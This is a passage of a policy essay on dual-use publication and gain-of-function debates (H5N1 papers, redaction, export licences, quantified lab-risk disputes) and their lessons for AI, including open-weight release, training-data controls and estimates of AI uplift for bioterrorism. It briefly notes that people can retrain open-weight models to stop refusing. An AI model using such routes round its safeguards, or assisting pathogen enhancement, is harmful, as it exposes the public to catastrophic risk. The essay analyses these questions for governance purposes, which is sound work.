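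The journals agreed to delay publication and consider the cuts, though no law required it. *Science* insisted on a written plan for supplying the details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. In February 2012, a WHO meeting of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries recommended publishing both papers in full. One worry was that some countries might stop sending flu samples if the United States restricted the results, because an international agreement links sharing samples to a share in the benefits of the research.

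The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and this time it heard a classified security briefing.

| | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Place of research | United States | Netherlands |
| Journal | *Nature*, in Britain | *Science*, in the United States |
| NSABB advice, December 2011 | Withhold details (unanimous) | Withhold details (unanimous) |
| NSABB advice, March 2012 | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish after further revision (12 votes to 6) |
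| Publication | May 2012 | June 2012 |

In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so they would not enable misuse in the near term. It also argued that the data might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation. The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus with both properties.

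The six dissenters thought that his paper already contained such information. To them, the modified viruses appeared as harmful as the natural strain, which is often fatal in people. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path from laboratory ones and existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

The official findings don't rank the reasons for the reversal, so it is hard to say how much the new evidence changed the members' minds. Ken Berns, who sat on the NSABB, told Holtcamp that the members had discovered "they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency would agree to distribute the redacted details. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then announced that they would not in future consider removing key details from a paper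 or restricting them to selected readers.

### A licence to publish

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. Many officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for the purpose, so they turned to export controls, which exist to keep weapons technology from spreading. European Union rules required a licence for exporting applied research of this kind but exempted fundamental research. Fouchier said his work was fundamental and at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

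He eventually applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to challenge the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. An appeal court annulled that judgment in mid-2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to complain about. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that the judges never decided whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence.

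Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, thought Fouchier's position was inconsistent. In this dispute Fouchier called the research fundamental, but elsewhere he presented it as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. Van der Bruggen also saw practical problems with the licence. A Dutch scientist might not formally need one to publish in a Dutch journal, even though foreigners could read the paper online within minutes. It was also unclear whether a scientist needed one to speak at a conference abroad.

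Fouchier had broken no rule before he tried to publish. His laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project, and he had sat on the advisory board for the code of conduct. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later recommended a small permanent board to advise scientists on such risks from the start of a project. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted the decision because both offices belong to the government and export is only part of the problem. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, August 2015) still described the legal basis for licensing publications as unclear.

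### Where the case for redaction broke down

Redaction makes sense if the omitted details would help someone misuse the research, if redaction would keep that person from getting them, and if scientists who needed them could still get them.

The NSABB's members disagreed about how much the details mattered. Repeating the work would have taken considerable skill even with the full papers. But published methods can let people copy an experiment they could not have designed, and the Congressional Research Service counted this among the risks. Redaction would have done little to stop an expert team, because both groups had used well-known techniques and the redacted papers would still have shown that the experiment was possible. It would not have mattered to a complete novice either. It could only have hindered people with skills between those two levels, and nobody had a good estimate of how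 many of them wanted to start a pandemic.

The omitted details also looked hard to contain. Fouchier had already described the work in Malta, and it is almost impossible to control a manuscript once it exists. A foreign journal could have published what an American one had cut, or the authors could have posted it online. But this was never properly tested, because the full papers appeared before anyone could see whether the details would stay secret.

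The plan to give the details to those who needed them failed. One study had taken place in the Netherlands and the other was going to a British journal, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the missing parts. US policy also barely allowed for partial secrecy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left fundamental research either open or classified. It was too late to classify work done in ordinary laboratories.

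Withholding details also created a problem under US export law. Research that scientists intend to publish openly is usually exempt from export controls, but it can lose the exemption if they keep it back. American scientists might then have needed a licence even to discuss the withheld details with foreigners, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*. Those foreigners included health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, who perhaps had the best reason to want the details.

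This was largely an administrative failure, and it does not show that controlled sharing is impossible. Even the NSABB members who disagreed about Fouchier's paper agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share such research selectively. An AI company that already checks its users and controls what each can see has some of the systems that the NSABB lacked.

### Three other papers

In 2005 scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and a separate team described a reconstructed live virus. They wanted to know why the virus had been so deadly. The NSABB reviewed the work shortly before publication and supported it, and the journals judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Seven years later, when anyone could already read the sequence, the government put the reconstructed virus on its list of fifteen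 agents that needed special oversight.

Redaction worked better in 2013, when researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no available antitoxin could neutralise. They agreed to leave out the genetic sequence, which they didn't need in order to announce the discovery, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence is now public. That finding gave a natural reason to lift the restriction, while the H5N1 papers had no comparable point at which the danger would end.

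A 2018 paper described how a team at the University of Alberta had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, as a possible basis for a safer smallpox vaccine. The US policy of 2012 did not apply, because the work was funded by a pharmaceutical company, Tonix, and horsepox was not on the policy's list. This made the journal's review an unusually important check. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

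*PLOS ONE* published the horsepox synthesis paper. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* concludes that the paper offered general guidance to experienced people, much of it already in print, rather than a recipe for smallpox. This is a reasonable defence of publishing that paper, but it would be a worse rule for a whole field. Each new paper can add a little to what is already available, and an editor who looks only at the addition may never find one large enough to refuse.

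### How often journals refuse

Most journals have never prepared for such a decision. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, and colleagues (2011) wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Holtcamp reports that 155 replied and that twelve of these (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers. Only nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

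Journals that do screen their submissions flag very few. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that three of the 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the ASM's journals after they adopted the 2003 statement went for extra security review, or about one in 5,300. The publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions over dual-use concerns between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. By 2023 the ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns.

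A study of 127 editors-in-chief found none who had refused a paper on security grounds alone, but Nightingale's *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* describes an editor who had rejected two. One was about defeating tests for smallpox. Its author would not make the changes the editor wanted, and the paper was later published elsewhere. The other modelled airborne anthrax attacks.

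Such low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that journals miss them. There is some evidence that they are rare. Researchers at NIH examined 734 documents that scientists had submitted to its biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They initially flagged 1.6% as possible research of concern, but after a closer look they decided that none of the work could readily be used to harm the public. Finding none in 734 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean about 65 dangerous papers among the ASM's 16,000. But these documents were different from journal papers, and a microbiology journal probably receives more worrying work than the average laboratory produces.

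Journals probably also miss some papers they should flag. US spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, and Rappert finds it remarkable that journals flagged so few papers despite so much work on dangerous pathogens. Scientists and editors usually have no training in security and no access to secret intelligence. The mousepox researchers and their editors could not see what the government knew about the spread of smallpox. The early review procedures also did not specify how to weigh a future benefit against a future attack. An unsure editor can easily favour the benefit, because the authors have described it in detail.

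The H5N1 case suggests that counting rejections is a poor way to measure danger. All 23 members of an expert panel initially thought publishing the details would do more harm than good, and six still wanted to withhold Fouchier's results at the end. The statistics record both papers simply as published. At this stage a refusal means researchers lose years of work, and it may not keep the information secret, so an editor has reason to publish even a paper that should never have existed. A better test would be to have security experts review a random sample of the papers that nobody flagged.

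At an international meeting in 2008, journal editors said they did not want to be the only gatekeepers and asked for review to begin when a project is proposed. US policy has since moved in that direction.

### When the company is its own editor

A journal's editor does not normally work for the authors, so even weak editorial review provides some independence. An AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can write the report, decide what to leave out and post it on its own website. It may also profit from publication, since impressive results attract investors and staff.

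*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, looks for remedies in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology. It recommends that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and that researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before they publish a finding or share a model. Companies would also time-stamp sensitive findings and store them in private repositories. The time stamp could let researchers prove later that they were first, which would remove one of the usual reasons to publish quickly.

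Wasil and colleagues argue that sharing less would make accidents and misuse less likely and would ease the pressure on companies to race one another. They add that publication is irreversible, while a company that withholds a finding can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if a company keeps quiet about a flaw and someone exploits it in another company's model. Wasil and colleagues accept that secrecy can exclude outside researchers who would have found such flaws. The review boards they propose would consist of employees, so the company would still be judging its own work.

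Redaction may be more practical for AI findings than it was for H5N1. When the BioTIER team withheld the name of the topic that nearly every model handled badly, only the ten developers who had to fix the problem needed to know it, and telling them would be fairly easy. But the topic is harder to keep secret, because anyone with access to the same models can test them and may find it on their own. Secrecy will matter less once the developers have corrected their filters, much as withholding the botulinum sequence mattered less once an antitoxin was known to work.

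### Models that cannot be recalled

A company can also publish the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It first released a small version, with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

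Staged release gave outsiders nine months to study the smaller models and build tools to detect their output, but it did not give OpenAI control over the technology. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing. GPT-2 was too weak to be a good test of whether delay can prevent serious harm, but it is better evidence that a delay ends when somebody else catches up.

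Open weights resemble a journal article more than a chatbot does, because a developer, like an author, cannot recall the copies. They are worse in one respect, since readers of Fouchier's paper had to supply their own expertise, while a capable model can explain a method, answer questions about it and help when something goes wrong. A company that finds its chatbot answers too much can add a filter within days. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and train it to stop refusing.

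The remaining option is to keep the model from ever learning the most dangerous material. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling newly created data before AI developers can get it. They sort biological data into five levels according to what a model might learn from it.

| Biosecurity Data Level | What the data could teach a model |
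|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form |

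Data at level 0 would stay completely open, and restrictions would tighten with each level. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs inside a secure system and take away only results that had passed a check. Several health databases already work like this, including OpenSAFELY in England, though not for training large AI models. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. This is close to the system the NSABB asked for in 2012, except that it would be in place before the dangerous results existed.

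Two biological models provide some evidence that withholding data works. ESM3, which designs proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, which models genomes, was poor at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. If the data are public, others can therefore easily undo one developer's decision to exclude them, which is the best argument for controlling data at their source.

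The proposal can't do much about data that are already public, including results like Fouchier's, which would now belong at level 4. Its levels also rest on the assumption that, to learn the most dangerous skills, a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can do this reliably, the controls would have to cover much larger amounts of ordinary data and would do much more harm to science.

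The clearest recent measurement for general-purpose models comes from hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

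Hacking may be especially hard to remove, because it draws on ordinary programming knowledge that no developer would want to give up. A missing laboratory measurement may be harder for a model to infer from the rest of biology, as the results for ESM3 and Evo 2 suggest. Moonshot released the weights publicly on 4 November, so anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can now try to teach the model what the company left out.

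## Weighing benefit against risk: the gain-of-function dispute

When the members of the NSABB voted on the bird flu papers, they weighed benefit against risk mostly in words. Over the next few years, several scientists tried to quantify the risk of such experiments. Two of their estimates of the yearly chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million, even though both drew on the same record of laboratory accidents.

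### The case for the experiments

Animals carry many kinds of flu virus, and governments can prepare vaccines against only a few. Supporters argue that if experiments show which genetic changes help a virus spread among mammals, health officials can look for those changes in wild viruses and prepare for the most threatening ones first. Daniel Jernigan, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said his agency had used such information when the bird flu H5N1 infected people in Cambodia and when assessing another bird flu, H7N9. He was speaking at a meeting whose slides appear in the NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016).

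Vaccines and drugs depend on gain-of-function work more directly. Vaccine makers need flu strains that grow well, and making a strain grow better counts as a gain of function. Before regulators will approve an antiviral drug, its developers have to find out how a virus might become resistant to it.

Supporters also say that safer experiments can't answer some questions. Before 2011, experts disagreed about whether H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat, and researchers could prove that the virus could spread between mammals only by making a version that did. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, adds that flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every 30 years over the past century. He thinks the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, so the world has good reason to study how it might happen.

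### The case against

Most critics accept that the experiments produce knowledge, but ask what else the same money and effort could produce. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that funders should compare a research programme that includes these experiments with one that spends the money on safer virology, vaccines or surveillance. The alternative research would also bring the kind of unforeseeable benefits that supporters often cite in defence of the experiments.

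The epidemiologist Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby also doubted that the experiments would improve surveillance. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, so there is no evidence that warning signs from the laboratory improve predictions. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs. Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the disputed experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby could see no effect of the results on later preparations.

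The harm could also be global. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. It allows an experiment that endangers life only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough and no safer method would provide it. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, points out that the Code concerns research on human subjects, so the critics are extending it. The extension seems fair because a pandemic could reach people on the other side of the world who, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had no chance to read about the risks and decline.

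The two sides make their strongest arguments about different experiments. Supporters' best examples are vaccine strains and drug resistance, while critics mainly object to making dangerous flu viruses more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby say they strongly support nearly all research on dangerous pathogens.

### An estimate in five inputs

Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate in December 2014. They called it illustrative and wanted people without a stake in the outcome to do a fuller one.

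They first estimated the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories registered to handle certain dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The registered laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), which gives about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. The authors treated this as a minimum because the total included laboratories at other safety levels.

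One infected worker does not necessarily start a pandemic. A simulation of an escaped flu virus put the chance that it would spread widely at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave estimates from 5% to 60%. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Nobody can know in advance how deadly a new strain would be, so the risk estimate used fatality rates of 1% for a much weakened virus and 60% for one as lethal as H5N1 has been in recorded human cases.

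| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads globally | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | **0.01%** | **0.12%** |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic** | **17 million** | **1.6 billion** |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **1,700** | **1.9 million** |

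The published range is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths, which differs slightly because of rounding. Lipsitch and Inglesby also put the lowest death toll of a pandemic at 2 million, but their inputs give 17 million, and only 17 million is consistent with their figures for expected deaths.

The low estimate of 1,700 deaths a year is a long-run average. A laboratory could operate for 10,000 years and cause one pandemic that killed 17 million people. The high estimate combines the worst value of every input, which makes it much less plausible than any one of those values.

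A second set of data gave higher figures. Laboratories run by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, that rate gives between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

The paper lists reasons its risk estimate could be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the accident data came from the United States, and laboratories in some other countries may be less careful.

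### Fouchier's reply

In January 2015 Fouchier replied that historical averages did not account for the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. He kept the calculation's structure and changed the inputs. The table shows how much each change lowers the risk.

| What Fouchier changed | His reason | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Viral infections only | None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he used "less than one" in place of four | 4 |
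| Number of workers | Ten people had access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Containment and training | Sealed cabinets, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | About 65% effective | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an incident | About 80% effective | 5 |
| Less virus released by an infected worker | Vaccination and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 |
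| Weaker spread | The viruses were adapted to ferrets | 2 |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, reducing the rate to less than one in a million years. The other three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread. Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years, and he noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

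He also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic but gave no figure of his own. Even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest toll, his probabilities would imply at most one expected death per laboratory about every 20 years, compared with their highest published estimate of 1.4 million a year.

Three of Fouchier's factors (10, 100 and 100) are rough, round numbers, and together they lower his risk estimate by a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two sides would differ by a factor of about 400, which is still large but much easier to discuss.

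In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every change. They pointed out that when nobody has observed an event, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15% a year, close to the original 0.2%. Counting only laboratories that worked on viruses would raise it. Many workers in the accident record had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker releases by a factor of perhaps five to eight, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

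They also described three incidents at the CDC in 2014 in which staff removed infectious material from a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The secure laboratory's sealed cabinets and staff vaccinations could not protect people in the next laboratory to handle the material.

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, tried a compromise. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years but put the chance of global spread at 10%. For a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the result is:

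0.000001 × 0.1 × 140,000,000 = 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year

Klotz observed that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 14 potential deaths a year. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) objected that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. Replacing it with Fouchier's own figure of about one in 100,000 reduces the 14 deaths to 0.0014. But Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab.

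Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued, drawing on work on extreme risks, that when an estimate is as low as Fouchier's, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger than the chance it calculates. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right. The overall chance of a pandemic is then about one in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. His estimate is therefore not a good reason to call the risk negligible, although his precautions probably did make his laboratory safer than average.

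The exchange also showed that risk and benefit can depend on the same fact. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly among people, an escape is less dangerous, but the experiments are also a worse guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case where a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans. The risk would fall by three quarters, but at least three in four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms, so a supporter of the experiments can't easily combine a low estimate of the risk with a high estimate of the benefit.

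### The funding pause and the Gryphon analysis

By then the US government had paused new funding for work of this kind. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu in 2014, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017). Those accidents did not involve gain-of-function experiments, as *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (NSABB Working Group, 2016) acknowledges, but they revived the concerns that the H5N1 papers had raised. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

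The moratorium at first affected 18 of the more than 250 projects that NIH was funding on these viruses. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, later gave the total as 21. NIH granted exceptions to ten of them, according to Domain-b's *Critics applaud cautiously as US lifts ban on making lethal viruses* (2017). Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Collins as calling the remaining eleven "probably obsolete" by the end. NIH thus exempted almost half the projects while the government was still working out its policy.

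NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and the work took eight months. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) records interviews with 86 people, including flu and coronavirus researchers, officials and industry representatives. The report ran to about a thousand pages, and Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment on it.

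Gryphon did not try to settle how likely a pandemic was. It compared modified viruses with natural ones and asked how much the modification changed the risk. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented these main findings to the NSABB in January 2016:

- Only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic.
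- A flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose more risk than any known natural strain.
- Making bird flu more transmissible between people could raise the risk greatly, because natural strains barely spread that way.
- Theft and sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents. An insider who secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the accidental infections.
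- Some gain-of-function work had unique benefits, especially for vaccine production and drug approval. For predicting pandemics, other kinds of data contributed more, though gain-of-function data helped when a virus first emerged.

Gryphon used detailed simulations to assess the risk of accidents and a partly numerical method to assess the risk of deliberate harm. To assess benefits, it collected arguments from the literature, interviewed researchers and judged whether each claim was sound. Casagrande's summary included no estimate of how many lives the research might save.

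Inglesby objected that most of the people interviewed about benefits supported the research or worked for institutions that did. He wanted vaccine companies to say publicly whether they needed the most dangerous experiments. He also thought that including harmless work, such as improving vaccine strains, made the whole field look safer and more useful than the disputed part. Gryphon had used the 1918 flu as a benchmark, and Inglesby argued that an accident could be much less severe than that and still be a catastrophe. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, also questioned the choice of that strain.

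Fouchier and Inglesby were no closer on the main question after Gryphon's thousand-page analysis. Fouchier praised its broad look at benefits but complained that it ignored enhanced safety measures and long-term benefits. Asked which experiments were of greatest concern, he said none so far were, compared with nature. Inglesby still opposed funding the riskiest work unless someone could validate a highly compelling benefit.

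### What three pauses were waiting for

The 2014 pause was the third time work on a disputed kind of biology had stopped. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the hazards. The second pause followed the H5N1 papers. In January 2012, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause and ended it after about a year.

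| Pause | Who imposed it | What it was waiting for | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | An assessment of the hazards and safe ways to work | Agreement at Asilomar on containment matched to risk, then the NIH Guidelines |
| 2012–13 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | Public discussion and better rules | New rules in some countries; the US framework for funding such work came about a month after the pause ended |
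| 2014–17 | The US government, through funding | A risk-benefit analysis and a new policy | Both, but no agreed measure of acceptable risk |

The 1974 pause had the most manageable aim, because scientists could match containment to the risk of each type of experiment without agreeing on how valuable it was. The researchers who paused in 2012 wanted time to find "the best solutions", and it is hard to tell when that goal has been met. They also decided for themselves when to end the pause, and by their own account they resumed before some countries had met the conditions.

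During the government's pause, the NSABB Working Group concluded in a draft that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify their risks. Relman had complained that this conclusion, in an earlier draft, merely repeated the starting point because it did not say which studies it meant. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system of oversight, and the government did so in December 2017, when it adopted P3CO.

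CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes eight criteria for funding. One was that no equally effective but less risky method could answer the question. Another was that the risks and benefits were justified. After a three-year pause, the hardest part of the decision, weighing risks against benefits, was still left to the reviewers' judgement. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told *The New York Times* that the rules should have required benefits to outweigh risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a quantitative assessment of each experiment.

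### From AI test results to expected deaths

AI companies test whether their models can help with dangerous biology, but a test score does not show how many people might die as a result. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, built a risk model to connect the two. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers one narrow threat: a person or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

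The calculation resembles Lipsitch and Inglesby's. It multiplies the number of people in a group, the share who could make the virus, the share whom safeguards would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Righetti then asks what would change if AI reached two thresholds. The first is raising the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points in a controlled trial. The second is helping people write attack plans that an expert panel found satisfactory.

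| Input or result | Baseline | With AI at both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make the virus (of 150,000) | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could (of 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could (of 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Graduates who would try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Other people who would try each year | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
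| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.05%** |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **2,000** | **14,000** |

These figures assume no new safeguards. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, which matches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The results come from repeated simulations, so multiplying the central inputs does not reproduce them exactly. The 90% range for the last figure runs from about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths. Because the range extends so far above the middle estimate of 14,000, the average over all the simulations would be higher than that estimate.

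Six specialists and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their middle estimate with AI was 8,000 deaths a year, ranging from 550 to 250,000. These estimates were much closer together than those in the flu dispute. But the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis and using the same model, so their estimates were not independent of it. Righetti warns that experts can reach very different conclusions with similar models, and gives Fouchier and Klotz as an example.

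The weakest input is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack, because such attacks have been extremely rare and provide little data. If the true share in every group were a tenth of the estimate, expected deaths would also fall to a tenth, regardless of what the AI could do.

### How much AI helps people with biology

Controlled studies can improve the estimate of one input, the share of people who could do the work. They compare participants who use an AI model with participants who have only the internet or other ordinary resources.

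Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some of them probably rejected or misused good answers.

The effect in a real laboratory was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) followed 153 novices through tasks representing work in viral genetics. Participants with AI did about 1.4 times as well, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered their success or more than doubled it. Many participants lacked basic laboratory skills, and wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed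 them.

That trial gives no firm evidence that mid-2025 models had reached Righetti's first threshold. It offers only weak reassurance about late-2026 models, which are considerably more capable.

Experienced people may gain more. Anthropic's system card (a technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which 33 doctoral-level biologists planned for catastrophic scenarios. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, although no plan was fully workable. This was a written exercise. A laboratory trial of experienced biologists would be more informative, since they can spot a model's mistakes and already know how to use the equipment.

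### The missing side of the calculation

Righetti's model estimates harm but not benefit, and the controlled studies have the same gap. If AI nearly doubles a biologist's score on a dangerous task, it may well speed up vaccine research too, but none of these trials estimated how many treatments would arrive sooner. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models could speed up some laboratory work, which is useful, but estimating the number of lives saved would take much more evidence.

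Harm is easier to quantify than benefit in one respect, because a modeller can describe a single disaster and estimate the deaths. Benefits come from thousands of small improvements, and it is hard to say which of them would have happened anyway. Without an estimate of the benefits, a company could refuse too much because it has a number only for the harm, or too little because it imagines a benefit as large as a cure for cancer.

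Lipsitch and Inglesby's idea of comparing alternatives simplifies the problem. A misuse team usually chooses between a model with a certain safeguard and the same model without it, rarely between AI and no AI, so it needs to know only the benefit that the safeguard would block. Suppose a filter prevented half of the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's central estimate. It would be worth having unless its refusals caused more than 6,000 deaths a year by delaying medical research. The team could ask biologists which projects had stalled and for how long.

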